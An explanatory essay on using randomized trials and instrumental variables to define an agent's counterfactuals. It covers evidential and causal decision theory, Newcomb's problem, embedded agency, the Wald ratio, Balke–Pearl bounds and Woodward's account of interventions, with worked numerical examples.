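# Randomized Interventions and Instrumental Variables as a Basis for an Agent's Counterfactuals

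## What is an agent asking when it asks what would happen if it acted otherwise?

An action counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if an agent took a given action, including an action it will not take. An agent that chooses by weighing consequences relies on such statements because it has to compare the results of its options but sees the results of only one. Statisticians face the same problem when they ask what a medicine did for a patient, who cannot both take it and go without. They vary the treatment by something unrelated to everything else, such as a coin toss, and observe what follows. In a small literature on artificial agents, researchers similarly use random events to supply action counterfactuals. Whether that can work depends first on what "would happen if" means, and the phrase has two common meanings that can lead to opposite choices.

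### Seeing and setting

Suppose 1,000 people catch an infection. Half the cases are severe and half are mild, and most of the people who take a certain drug have severe cases. The drug raises everyone's chance of recovering within a week by ten percentage points, from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
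|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The conditional probability of Y given X, written P(Y | X), is the share of X cases in which Y also holds, or P(Y and X) divided by P(X). Here P(recovery | drug) is 58% and P(recovery | no drug) is 72%. Both figures are accurate, but the difference between them reflects which people take the drug. Someone who saw only the bottom row would mistake it for harm done by the drug. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, so the two would correlate even if the drug had no effect.

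To ask about the drug itself, one needs a different quantity, P(recovery | do(drug)), where do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard recipe, which starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In this graph arrows run from severity to drug, from severity to recovery and from drug to recovery. The recipe is to delete every arrow that points into X, set X to the chosen value, and recompute only what lies downstream. Once the arrow from severity to drug has gone, half the drug-takers are severe cases and half are mild, as in the population at large, so the chance of recovery is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Without the drug the same sum gives 60%. Writing S for severity:

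P(Y | X = x) = Σₛ P(Y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Conditioning weights the severe and mild cases by how common they are among people who took the drug, and intervening weights them by how common they are among everybody.

Statisticians often make the same point without a graph. They give each patient two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Nobody ever observes both for the same patient. P(Y | do(X = 1)) describes Y(1) across all 1,000 people, while P(Y | X = 1) describes Y(1) only among the 500 who took the drug. Those 500 would have recovered at a rate of 48% without the drug, so it raised their recovery rate by 10 percentage points, even though their 58% is lower than the other group's 72%.

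### Two rules for choosing

Decision theorists disagree about which of these quantities an agent should use. Both camps tell the agent to maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates it as E[U | A = a], the expected utility conditional on taking action a, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses E[U | do(A = a)], the expected utility under an intervention that sets the action to a. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats the statistician's potential outcomes as causal decision theory under another name.

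The split follows a distinction in ordinary speech. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we take this as a hypothesis about the actual past, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, since he did not. If we take it as a supposition about how things might have gone, we expect that he would have used them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a more everyday example, in which a person chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we guess that she had a reason, maybe that a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she *were* to take the $1, she would just be $99 poorer.

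The two rules agree in most decisions. The best-known exception is a problem that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

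Conditioning treats the choice as evidence about what she foresaw:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher conditional value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

In the graph for the interventional answer, the agent's predisposition causes both its choice and the prediction, which fixes the contents of the closed box. Predisposition plays the role that severity played in the drug example. The operation do(A = a) deletes the arrow from predisposition to choice, so the probability that the closed box is full stays at some value p whichever action the agent considers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so an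 agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, and because it is easy to predict, it usually finds the closed box empty.

Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without agreeing. The case for taking one box is that people who do so get a million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the two-boxers' reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see into the closed box would advise the agent to take both, whatever she saw there. Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour one-boxing, answer that the predictor rewards only the choice itself, regardless of how the agent reasons, so any agent that predictably takes one box gets the money.

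The drug example is a problem for anyone who finds conditioning obviously right. A patient who does not know how severe the infection is, and who conditions on taking the drug, compares 58% with the drug to 72% without it and refuses a medicine that would help whether or not the infection is severe. The causal graph has the same shape as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a gene-like lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, turning one problem into the other by renaming the variables. They think the two cases still differ, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not, but a graph that records only causes cannot represent that difference.

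### When the agent is part of the world

So far, this report has treated the agent as somewhat separate from its problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent, Alexei, who plays a video game by sending button presses and receiving pixels. For Alexei, "what if I pressed the other button?" has a clear meaning because the game is a function and he can give it a different input. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and other parts of that world can model her. Emmy's action is one more fact about her environment, which has no separate input where she could substitute a different action.

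An artificial agent that can read its own source code may be able to predict its own actions. Suppose it becomes certain that it will not take action A. Then P(A) = 0, and the conditional probability of any result B given A is P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, this problem applies to every option but one. The program will take exactly one action, and a complete description of the world gives all the others probability zero.

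EDT then has nothing to compare. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent skips any action of probability zero, so an agent certain that it will one-box, or certain that it will two-box, does so whatever it believes about the predictor. A related failure is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasons its way to taking a $5 bill when it could have taken a $10 bill.

If an agent is slightly unsure what it will do, the fraction is well defined, but it can still lead to a bad choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very occasionally a cosmic ray strikes its circuits and makes it do the opposite of what it decided, and it must then pay $1,000 for a check-up. If the agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, it also believes that when it does take the $100, a cosmic ray is the cause. Conditional on taking the $100 it expects to lose $900,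 so it takes the $1, and its belief about itself stays correct. This is confounding again, now in the agent's model of itself, because the cosmic ray causes both the unusual action and the $1,000 bill.

CDT avoids the division by zero because do(A = a) overrides whatever the agent was going to do. But the agent needs a graph in which its action is a single node whose incoming arrows can be cut, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that an embedded agent can easily draw one. A detailed enough model contains transistors but no node labelled "action". Treating the action as a single node can also lose important information. For example, if some choices take more computation than others and the machine might overheat, a model without the transistors may not include the heat they produce.

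If a predictor has run a copy of the agent's program, cutting the arrow into the agent's action leaves the copy's output unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A defender of CDT will say that the copy has already finished running, so it is right to hold its output fixed. The recipe for do() cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes the graph as given.

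### Letting a coin supply the alternative

Random variation seems to avoid several of these difficulties. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets the drug in the infection example. The coin flip doesn't depend on severity, so in a large trial both groups contain severe and mild cases in equal numbers, and the conditional probabilities are 70% and 60%. Conditioning now gives the interventional answer, even if nobody measured severity or knew that it mattered. When a coin flip can't determine who takes the drug but can make people more likely to take it, statisticians use it as an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the action, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. Both methods rest on assumptions that statisticians have spelled out with some care.

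The coin can also be placed inside the agent, where it determines the action on a small fraction of occasions. Every action then has a probability above zero, so conditioning on an action is always defined. Unusual actions come from the coin, which has no bearing on anything else, rather than from cosmic rays or hidden motives. In general, this suggests defining what would happen if an agent acted otherwise as whatever a suitable random variation of its action would reveal.

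One can read the proposal as a claim about measurement. On this reading, something other than the coin, such as the causal structure of the world, determines what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. The coin is an instrument for finding this out, and like a thermometer, it can be wrong. *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post on an online forum, fits this reading because its agent's predictions can be right or wrong. The agent takes an exploratory action a small part of the time, which lets it compute counterfactuals by conditioning, and its score depends partly on how accurately it predicted the result of the action it actually took.

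One can also read it as a definition, on which "what would happen if the agent did A" simply means "what happens when the random event selects A". Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, defines counterfactuals this way. He picks a random event that an AI cannot influence, makes something that matters depend on it (such as whether anyone reads the AI's output), and defines the counterfactual as the case where the event comes out the other way. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* makes a more mathematical attempt for agents that reason about their own programs, using an auxiliary random variable that is independent of the action. Its author later added a warning that the article has major flaws, one being that the results depend heavily on the choice of variable. A definition is attractive because it needs no prior theory of what counterfactuals are, which an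 embedded agent lacks. But it also leaves no independent fact that could show that the random event gives the wrong counterfactual.

Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. The closed box is then equally likely to be full however the coin lands, and over many rounds the tosses that lead to two-boxing earn $1,000 more on average. If the coin is a measuring device, a one-boxer can accept the result and still object that it measured the wrong thing, because the predictor does foresee a choice the agent makes by its own reasoning. If the coin defines the alternatives, that objection fails and the agent should take both boxes. Nate Soares argued this in reply to Armstrong, saying that an agent that decided by such counterfactuals would be following causal decision theory. Armstrong answered that he had meant them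 only for outside events that could have gone another way, such as whether somebody pressed a button, and not for an agent's own decisions.

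## How do randomization and instruments reveal what would have happened?

Assigning a drug by coin toss lets us estimate the average difference between two potential outcomes, even though nobody sees both for the same patient. The argument rests on several assumptions, and all of them must hold for an agent to apply it to its own choices. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. E[Y] is the share of patients who recover. The target is the drug's average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's potential outcomes with and without the drug.

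### From two group averages to an average effect

In principle, how patient i fares could depend on what every patient in the trial takes, so the full potential outcome would be Yᵢ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Four assumptions make the problem manageable:

- No interference: a patient's outcome does not depend on what other patients take, so Yᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Yᵢ(xᵢ).
- Consistency: a patient who takes action x has the outcome Y(x), however the patient came to take it. There are no hidden versions of the drug with different effects.
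- Independence: X is unrelated to the pair (Y(0), Y(1)).
- Positivity: 0 < P(X = 1) < 1, so each action has some chance of happening.

The derivation starts from what anyone can observe.

1. The difference in group means is E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]. Positivity guarantees that both groups have members, so neither average is 0/0.
2. This equals E[Y(1) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0]. Without interference each patient has a single Y(1) and a single Y(0), and by consistency the outcomes in the treated group are values of Y(1) and those in the untreated group are values of Y(0).
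3. This equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The coin chose the treated group without regard to how its members would fare, so by independence their average Y(1) is the average for everybody. The same goes for Y(0) in the untreated group.
4. This equals E[Y(1) − Y(0)], because the difference between two averages over the same people is the average of their differences.

In an actual trial the two sides differ by an amount due to chance, which shrinks as the groups grow.

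Step 3 is the one that fails when patients choose for themselves. The gap between the 58% and the 72% in the infection example then splits into two parts:

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1] + (E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0])

The drug raised recovery among its takers by 58% − 48% = 10 points. But without the drug, the takers would have recovered less often than the others, a difference of 48% − 72% = −24 points. The two differences add up to −14 points, which makes the drug look harmful. Assigning the drug by coin flip makes the second difference zero.

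Deliberate choice tends to make that bracket large. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) contrasts the coin with a 1951 model by the economist A. D. Roy, in which each person takes up whichever of hunting or fishing they are better at. Suppose half the people would earn $10 a day hunting and $6 fishing, and the other half $4 hunting and $8 fishing. Each occupation would pay $7 on average if everybody did it. But because everyone picks the occupation that pays them more, hunters earn $10 and fishers earn $8, so hunting appears to pay $2 more. Independence requires that an agent's actions be unrelated to the potential outcomes, but the better the agent is at choosing, the more closely its actions follow them.

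The hunters also illustrate interference, because one hunter's success leaves fewer animals for the rest. Imbens mentions an experiment by Crépon and colleagues, who varied the scale of a job-training programme across labour markets and found that scale substantially changed the programme's average effect. A trial that trains few people would then be a poor guide to the effect of training everybody.

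We also need to assume exclusion, which means that the coin toss affects the outcome only through the action. This assumption is easy to overlook when everyone takes the action the coin assigns. Let Z be the result of the toss and Y(z, x) the outcome under toss z and action x. If everyone complies, a trial only produces Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0), so it measures the combined effect of the toss and the drug. To attribute that effect to the drug alone, we need Y(1, x) = Y(0, x) for each action x. Researchers give the untreated group a placebo partly for this reason. Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework*, find exclusion highly plausible when neither patients nor doctors know who received which treatment. They warn that it can fail if patients find out and change their behaviour.

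### The same result in a causal graph

In the graph of the infection example, the drug and recovery are associated through both the direct arrow and the path through severity. When a coin flip determines who takes the drug, an arrow from the coin flip replaces the arrow from severity to the drug, so only the direct path remains.

The coin flip thus removes from the trial itself the arrow into X that do(X = x) deletes from the causal diagram. P(S = s | X = x) then equals P(S = s), so conditioning on X = x gives the same result as intervening to set it. The philosopher James Woodward included this cutting of other causes in his definition of an intervention. If the chance of treatment has to differ between groups, for example because sicker patients are given a higher chance of treatment, the argument still holds within each group. It also holds within groups of people who share an inclination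 to take the drug.

The rest of the graph has to stay as it was. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, explain that a person with given characteristics who gets a given treatment must respond in the same way whether the treatment came about "by choice or by policy". This is the consistency assumption expressed in terms of graphs. It is a claim about the world, and randomizing the treatment does not make it true.

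### When the coin can only encourage

People often don't follow their random assignment. In 2008 the state of Oregon had more applicants than places in Medicaid, its public health insurance for people on low incomes, and drew names by lottery. As Small, Tan and colleagues (2014) describe in *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic*, some winners never applied or turned out to be ineligible, and some losers found insurance elsewhere. A year later, winners were only about 25 percentage points more likely than losers to be insured.

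Comparing the insured with the uninsured would bring confounding back, since people partly chose which group to be in. Comparing winners with losers avoids this, but it measures the effect of winning a lottery. To get from there to the effect of insurance, statisticians treat the lottery as an instrument. Let X(1) be the action a person would take with the encouragement (Z = 1) and X(0) the action without it. The conditions are:

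- Relevance: the instrument shifts the action, so P(X = 1 | Z = 1) differs from P(X = 1 | Z = 0).
- Independence: Z is unrelated to X(0), X(1) and every Y(z, x).
- Exclusion: Y(1, x) = Y(0, x) for each person and each action x, so we can write Y(x) as before.
- Monotonicity: X(1) ≥ X(0) for each person, so the encouragement puts nobody off.

Consistency and no interference must now hold for both the instrument and the action. Positivity need only hold for the instrument, so some people may have no chance of taking one of the actions.

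Everyone belongs to one of four types. Always-takers act whether or not they get the encouragement, never-takers refuse either way, compliers do as the instrument suggests, and defiers do the opposite. A person's outcome in group z is Y(X(z)). Because independence makes the two groups alike,

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(X(1)) − Y(X(0))]

For always-takers the bracket is Y(1) − Y(1) = 0, and for never-takers it is Y(0) − Y(0) = 0. It is Y(1) − Y(0) for compliers and the reverse for defiers. So the right-hand side is

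P(complier) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] − P(defier) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | defier]

By the same reasoning, E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0] = P(complier) − P(defier). Monotonicity sets P(defier) to zero, and relevance ensures that the share of compliers is not zero as well, so we can divide:

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

The left side is the Wald ratio, and every part of it is observable. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published this result in 1994. If everyone follows their coin-flip assignment, everyone is a complier, the denominator is 1, and the formula reduces to the difference in group means.

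### An example with invented numbers

Suppose we divide 2,000 patients by coin flip into two groups of 1,000, and doctors offer the drug to one group. Patients in the other group can still get it if they try. The patients fall into the following types, which nobody can see.

| Type | Number in each group | Recover in the offered group | Recover in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 200 | 100 (with drug) | 100 (with drug) |
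| Never-takers | 300 | 240 (without) | 240 (without) |
| Compliers | 500 | 375 (with drug) | 300 (without) |
| All | 1,000 | 715 | 640 |

The researchers see only this:

| Group | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 700 | 475 | 300 | 240 |
| Not offered | 200 | 100 | 800 | 540 |

The drug looks harmful if we compare everyone who took it (575/900 = 63.9%) with everyone who did not (780/1,100 = 70.9%). If we keep only patients who followed the coin flip, it looks useless (475/700 = 67.9% against 540/800 = 67.5%). The Wald ratio is (71.5% − 64%) / (70% − 20%) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, which is the true effect among compliers, (375 − 300)/500.

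The researchers can also work out the share of patients in each type. The 20% who took the drug without an offer must be always-takers, the 30% who refused an offer must be never-takers, and the remaining 50% are compliers. But the researchers cannot tell which patients are compliers, because a patient who accepted the offer might have obtained the drug without it.

Some economists and statisticians doubt that the effect on such a group is worth knowing. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE" (the local average treatment effect, another name for the complier effect). Imbens replies that it is a second-best answer, and compares it to the result of a trial that enrolled only men, which researchers should report while admitting that they lack a result for women. This is a fair defense of reporting the effect, but it is less helpful to someone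 who has to make a decision. Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Categorical Instrumental Variable Model* that using the complier effect to treat a new patient requires judging whether that patient would have been a complier. An agent that would never take some action, whatever nudged it, is like a never-taker, and no instrument of this kind reveals what the action would have done in its case.

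### How the ratio goes wrong

Physical randomization guarantees independence but not exclusion, which Imbens calls the most critical and usually the most controversial of the assumptions. One of his examples is the Vietnam draft lottery, which Angrist used as an instrument for military service to estimate how serving affected later earnings. Men whose lottery numbers put them at risk of being drafted, and who were fit but unwilling to serve, may have stayed in education or left the country. Either could have changed their earnings even though they never served.

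A small violation distorts the ratio more when fewer people comply. Suppose the offer itself, apart from the drug, raises everyone's recovery rate by one point. In the example above, the ratio rises from 15 to 17 points (8.5/0.50). With only 12% compliers, the same one-point effect would add more than 8 points.

Monotonicity is often reasonable when the instrument is an incentive, since people rarely turn something down because it has become easier to get. It is less reasonable when the instrument is a randomly assigned judge, because monotonicity requires a judge who is stricter on average to be at least as strict in every case. If there are defiers, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose 50% of people are compliers and gain 10 points from a drug, while 20% are defiers and gain 40. The numerator is 5 − 8 = −3 points and the denominator is 30%, so the ratio is −10 points for a drug that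 helps both groups. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) finds a related problem in the usual regression with background variables, where the estimate can be negative even though the treatment benefits everyone if the instrument encourages people in some groups and discourages people in others.

### Bounds for the whole population

Without monotonicity we can no longer isolate the compliers, but the data still limit the average effect on everybody. In the offered group, 47.5% took the drug and recovered, so at least 47.5% of people have Y(1) = 1. Another 22.5% took it and did not recover, so at most 77.5% of people have Y(1) = 1. The group without an offer gives looser limits on Y(1) but tighter ones on Y(0). In that group, 80% went without the drug, 54% recovering and 26% not, so between 54% and 74% of people have Y(0) = 1. Because the coin made the groups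 alike, we can combine these limits to place the average effect between 47.5 − 74 = −26.5 points and 77.5 − 54 = +23.5 points.

Balke and Pearl found a way to get the tightest possible limits. They sort people by how their action responds to the instrument (four ways) and how their outcome responds to the action (four ways), which makes 16 combinations of unknown size. Every observed frequency is a sum of some of the 16, and a standard optimization method, linear programming, finds the smallest and largest average effect that fits. Song and colleagues express the same limits through inequalities. For each group z, action x and pair of outcomes a and b,

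P(Y(x) = a) ≤ 1 − P(X = x, Y ≠ a | Z = z)

P(Y(0) = a, Y(1) = b) ≤ P(X = 0, Y = a | Z = z) + P(X = 1, Y = b | Z = z)

The second line holds because someone with Y(0) = a and Y(1) = b must appear in the data either without the drug and with outcome a, or with the drug and with outcome b. The Balke–Pearl bounds are the smallest and largest values of P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) that satisfy all these inequalities. In the example they are still −26.5 and +23.5 points, and adding monotonicity does not narrow them. The uncertainty comes from always-takers, whom we never see without the drug, and never-takers, whom we never see with it. Together they make up half the population, so the interval is 50 points wide.

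Bounds can still settle the direction of an effect. In a Minneapolis experiment in the early 1980s, researchers used a lottery to choose which of three responses to recommend to police officers called to a domestic assault: arrest the suspect, send the suspect away for eight hours, or give advice. Officers sometimes did something else. From the 313 cases, Song and colleagues estimate that, compared with arrest, advice would raise the share of suspects who reoffended within six months by 1.9 to 25.2 percentage points, and sending suspects away would raise it by 5.7 to 34.3 points. Both intervals exclude zero without any assumption about how officers reacted to the lottery. However, the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Once Song and colleagues allow for chance, the first interval runs from −37.4 to 63.3 points.

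### Testing an instrument

Since exclusion and independence concern outcomes that nobody sees, economists long thought them untestable. Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, showed that data can sometimes contradict them. If Z is a valid instrument and the variables take separate values such as 0 and 1, then for every action x

Σᵧ max_z P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) ≤ 1

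To see why, take x = 0. Patients in one group who went without the drug and did not recover all have Y(0) = 0. Patients in the other group who went without it and did recover all have Y(0) = 1. Because the groups are alike, these two shares cannot exceed P(Y(0) = 0) and P(Y(0) = 1), respectively, so their sum cannot exceed 1. In the example the largest such sum is 26% + 54% = 80%, so the instrument passes. If nobody had taken the drug in either group and the offer had still raised recovery from 60% to 70%, the sum would be 40% + 70% = 110%, and the offer would have to be affecting recovery other than through the drug.

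Pearl notes that if Z was set by a coin flip, it can't be linked to the outcome's hidden causes, so a violation of the inequality points to a direct effect of Z on the outcome. If a placebo has ruled out direct effects, a violation points to a flaw in how patients were assigned to groups. He also compares the inequality to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which limits the correlations that hidden common causes can produce.

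Passing the test is only weak evidence that an instrument is valid. Suppose the drug in the example does nothing, but the offer comes with a nurse's visit that helps only compliers, raising their recovery from 300 to 375 in 500. The numbers in the researchers' table would be the same, so the instrument would still pass, and the Wald ratio would still show a 15-point effect for a useless drug. Imbens notes that no test is sure to catch every violation, even with unlimited data. When the action can vary continuously, like a dose, Pearl conjectured that the inequality rules out nothing.

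Adding monotonicity makes the test sharper, and Imbens applies it to an experiment in which randomly chosen doctors received a letter encouraging flu vaccination. If the assumptions hold, the letter can only add people to the vaccinated group, so it cannot lower the share of patients who were both vaccinated and later hospitalized. That share was slightly lower with the letter (2.11%) than without it (2.16%). Taken literally, these figures imply a slightly negative hospitalization rate among vaccinated compliers. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not refute the assumptions, but Imbens had a separate reason to doubt them, because a doctor who gets the letter might also tell high-risk patients to avoid exposure.

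The Minneapolis data show that the test can detect an analyst's mistake. Suppose an analyst compares two of the responses by dropping every case in which the officer chose the third. The lottery was random, but the officer's choice depended on it, so the remaining cases are no longer comparable across recommendations. When Song and colleagues did this deliberately, no set of potential outcomes fitted the remaining data.

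### How strong must exclusion and independence be?

Song and colleagues compare versions of the exclusion and independence assumptions that differ in strength. Under the strongest exclusion assumption, the instrument has no direct effect on any individual. A weaker one lets the instrument change individual outcomes as long as the population's joint distribution of potential outcomes stays the same, for instance if it harms as many people as it helps. Another requires only that the instrument not change the distribution of any potential outcome among people with the same hidden characteristics.

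The strongest version of the independence assumption is that the instrument is unrelated both to what people would do and to how they would fare. Joint independence requires only that it be unrelated to how they would fare, so the instrument and the action may share a cause. Single-world independence applies to one instrument value and one action at a time, so it avoids assumptions about combinations of outcomes that could never occur together. In the latent-variable version, a hidden characteristic unrelated to the instrument accounts for all the confounding between action and outcome.

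Song and colleagues prove that five combinations of these assumptions, from the strictest to much looser ones, imply the same inequalities between the data and the potential outcomes, and therefore the same bounds on average effects and the same test. Someone who wants only the bounds can adopt the weaker assumptions without widening them. Data on the instrument, action and outcome cannot be used to tell which of the five combinations is true, however much is collected. Even weaker assumptions, which constrain each potential outcome separately, generally give wider bounds. The equivalence does not extend to the complier effect, which also needs monotonicity.

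### What would have happened in a single case

Even a perfect trial with unlimited patients may not settle how likely it is that a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. Suppose a trial among severe cases finds that 50% recover with the drug and 40% without. One population that fits has 40% who recover either way, 10% who recover only with the drug, and 50% who do not recover either way. Another has 50% who recover only with the drug, 40% who recover only *without* it, and 10% who do not recover either way. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have had an 80% chance of recovering without it in the first population and no chance in the second. The trial cannot distinguish these populations because it reveals how common each value of Y(1) and each value of Y(0) is, but not how they pair up within a person.

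Balke and Pearl attribute the gap to missing knowledge of mechanisms. In their example, Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Neither came tonight, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If his exceptions are due to things like illness, there is a 90% probability that he would have come. If they happen only when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does, then his absence tonight shows that he is not angry, and he would certainly have come. Sending Ann to parties at random would only reproduce the 90% figures, which fit both explanations. Bowden and colleagues mention designs that come closer to showing what would have happened in a single case, such as treating only one of a patient's eyes, but these need their own assumptions.

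An agent that maximizes expected utility often doesn't need the missing pairing. In both populations in the drug example, the drug is the better choice for a severe patient about whom nothing else is known, because the choice depends only on comparing the two rates, 50% and 40%. The pairing matters when someone asks afterward whether the drug saved a particular patient, or whether a product caused a particular injury.

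### Does every counterfactual need a definite answer?

Sorting people into compliers, defiers, always-takers and never-takers assumes there is a fact about what each would have done under the other toss. The general principle, which philosophers call Conditional Excluded Middle, is that either B would be the case if A were, or B would not be the case if A were. Robert Stalnaker accepted it and David Lewis rejected it. Suppose the world is chancy, and a patient would have had an 80% chance of recovery if she had taken the drug. Those who side with Lewis hold that it is false that she would have recovered and also false that she would not have, because either could have happened.

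Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, asks whether the complier theorem depends on Conditional Excluded Middle, one of the eight assumptions Lin counts behind it. Lin pictures potential outcomes as cards dealt by nature. Each person has one card for "if you take the treatment" and one for "if you don't", with the result printed on the hidden side. Two more cards determine whether the person will take the treatment under each assignment. A card turns over only when its condition comes true. The proof uses Conditional Excluded Middle when someone in the control group takes the treatment. To conclude that this person is either an always-taker or a defier, there must be a definite fact about what the person would have done in the treatment group.

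This gives Stalnaker's side an argument, which Lin models on a famous argument about mathematical objects. Our best theory of causal inference seems to need the principle, so we have reason to believe it. Lin then argues the other side by replacing each card with a shuffled deck. If 80% of the cards in a patient's treatment deck say "cured", the patient has an 80% chance of being cured if treated, and there is no further fact about which card would have come up.

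Let cᵢ(1) and cᵢ(0) be person i's chances of a cure with and without the treatment, and tᵢ(1) and tᵢ(0) the chances of taking it in the treatment and control groups. In the treatment group, the person's overall chance of a cure is tᵢ(1) · cᵢ(1) + (1 − tᵢ(1)) · cᵢ(0). Subtracting the same expression for the control group leaves (tᵢ(1) − tᵢ(0)) · (cᵢ(1) − cᵢ(0)), the person's degree of compliance times the effect of the treatment on that person. Averaging over people, the Wald ratio becomes

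Σᵢ (tᵢ(1) − tᵢ(0)) · (cᵢ(1) − cᵢ(0)) / Σᵢ (tᵢ(1) − tᵢ(0))

This is an average effect in which people are weighted by their compliance. If one person has compliance 0.8 and gains 30 points, and another has compliance 0.2 and loses 10, the ratio is 22 points, although the plain average is 10. When every deck holds a single card, the formula reduces to the ordinary complier effect. The calculation is the same, so researchers who thought they were estimating the complier effect can reinterpret their results without Conditional Excluded Middle. They still need randomization, exclusion, some compliance, and nobody with negative compliance. The chance factors that decide whether a person takes the treatment must also not otherwise affect that person's recovery. If a bad morning makes a patient both skip the pill and get worse, the chances no longer multiply in this way.

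Small and colleagues had reached a similar weighted average ten years earlier because of a practical problem. Researchers sometimes use a doctor's most recent prescription as an instrument for the next one. In an invented example, Dr. X would give a patient, Dave, a newer painkiller, and Dr. Y would give him an older one. If Dr. X last prescribed the newer drug and Dr. Y the older, Dave counts as a complier. If their previous patients needed the opposite drugs, he counts as a defier, though nothing about him has changed. Small and colleagues therefore assume only that compliers outnumber defiers within each kind of person, and find that the Wald ratio gives more weight to the kinds of people the instrument affects more.

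Lin favours Lewis's side but leaves the dispute open, suggesting that a defender of Conditional Excluded Middle could still argue that causal graphs with probabilities presuppose it. The dispute matters less for decisions than it might seem, because an agent can calculate expected utility from the chances in the deck. If Lewis is right, a trial may fail to reveal what would have happened in a single case because there is no such fact.

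## What must be true of a choice for it to count as an intervention?

A trial shows how patients fare when a coin flip decides what they take. Someone who reads the results and then makes up her own mind is not flipping a coin, so she has to ask whether her decision is enough like a coin flip for the results to apply. James Woodward spelled out what "enough like" would mean. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, a variable I counts as an intervention on an action X, with respect to an outcome Y, if it meets four conditions:

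1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. At some of its settings, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than through X.

Three of these resemble the conditions for an instrument.

| Woodward's condition | Instrument condition | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
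| I causes X | Relevance | An instrument may merely correlate with the action, for example through a shared cause |
| I is a switch | None | An instrument can leave the action's other causes in place |
| All paths go through X | Exclusion | They do not |
| I is independent of Y's other causes | Independence | An instrument must also be unrelated to how people respond to it, which is trivial if a switch makes everyone respond alike |

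An intervention differs from an instrument mainly by acting as a switch, which means that it alone determines whether someone gets the treatment. In the earlier example, offering a drug raised the number of takers from 200 to 700 in 1,000. An intervention would have raised it from 0 to 1,000. Everyone would then be a complier, which would remove the uncertainty about the average effect.

### Decisions that have causes of their own

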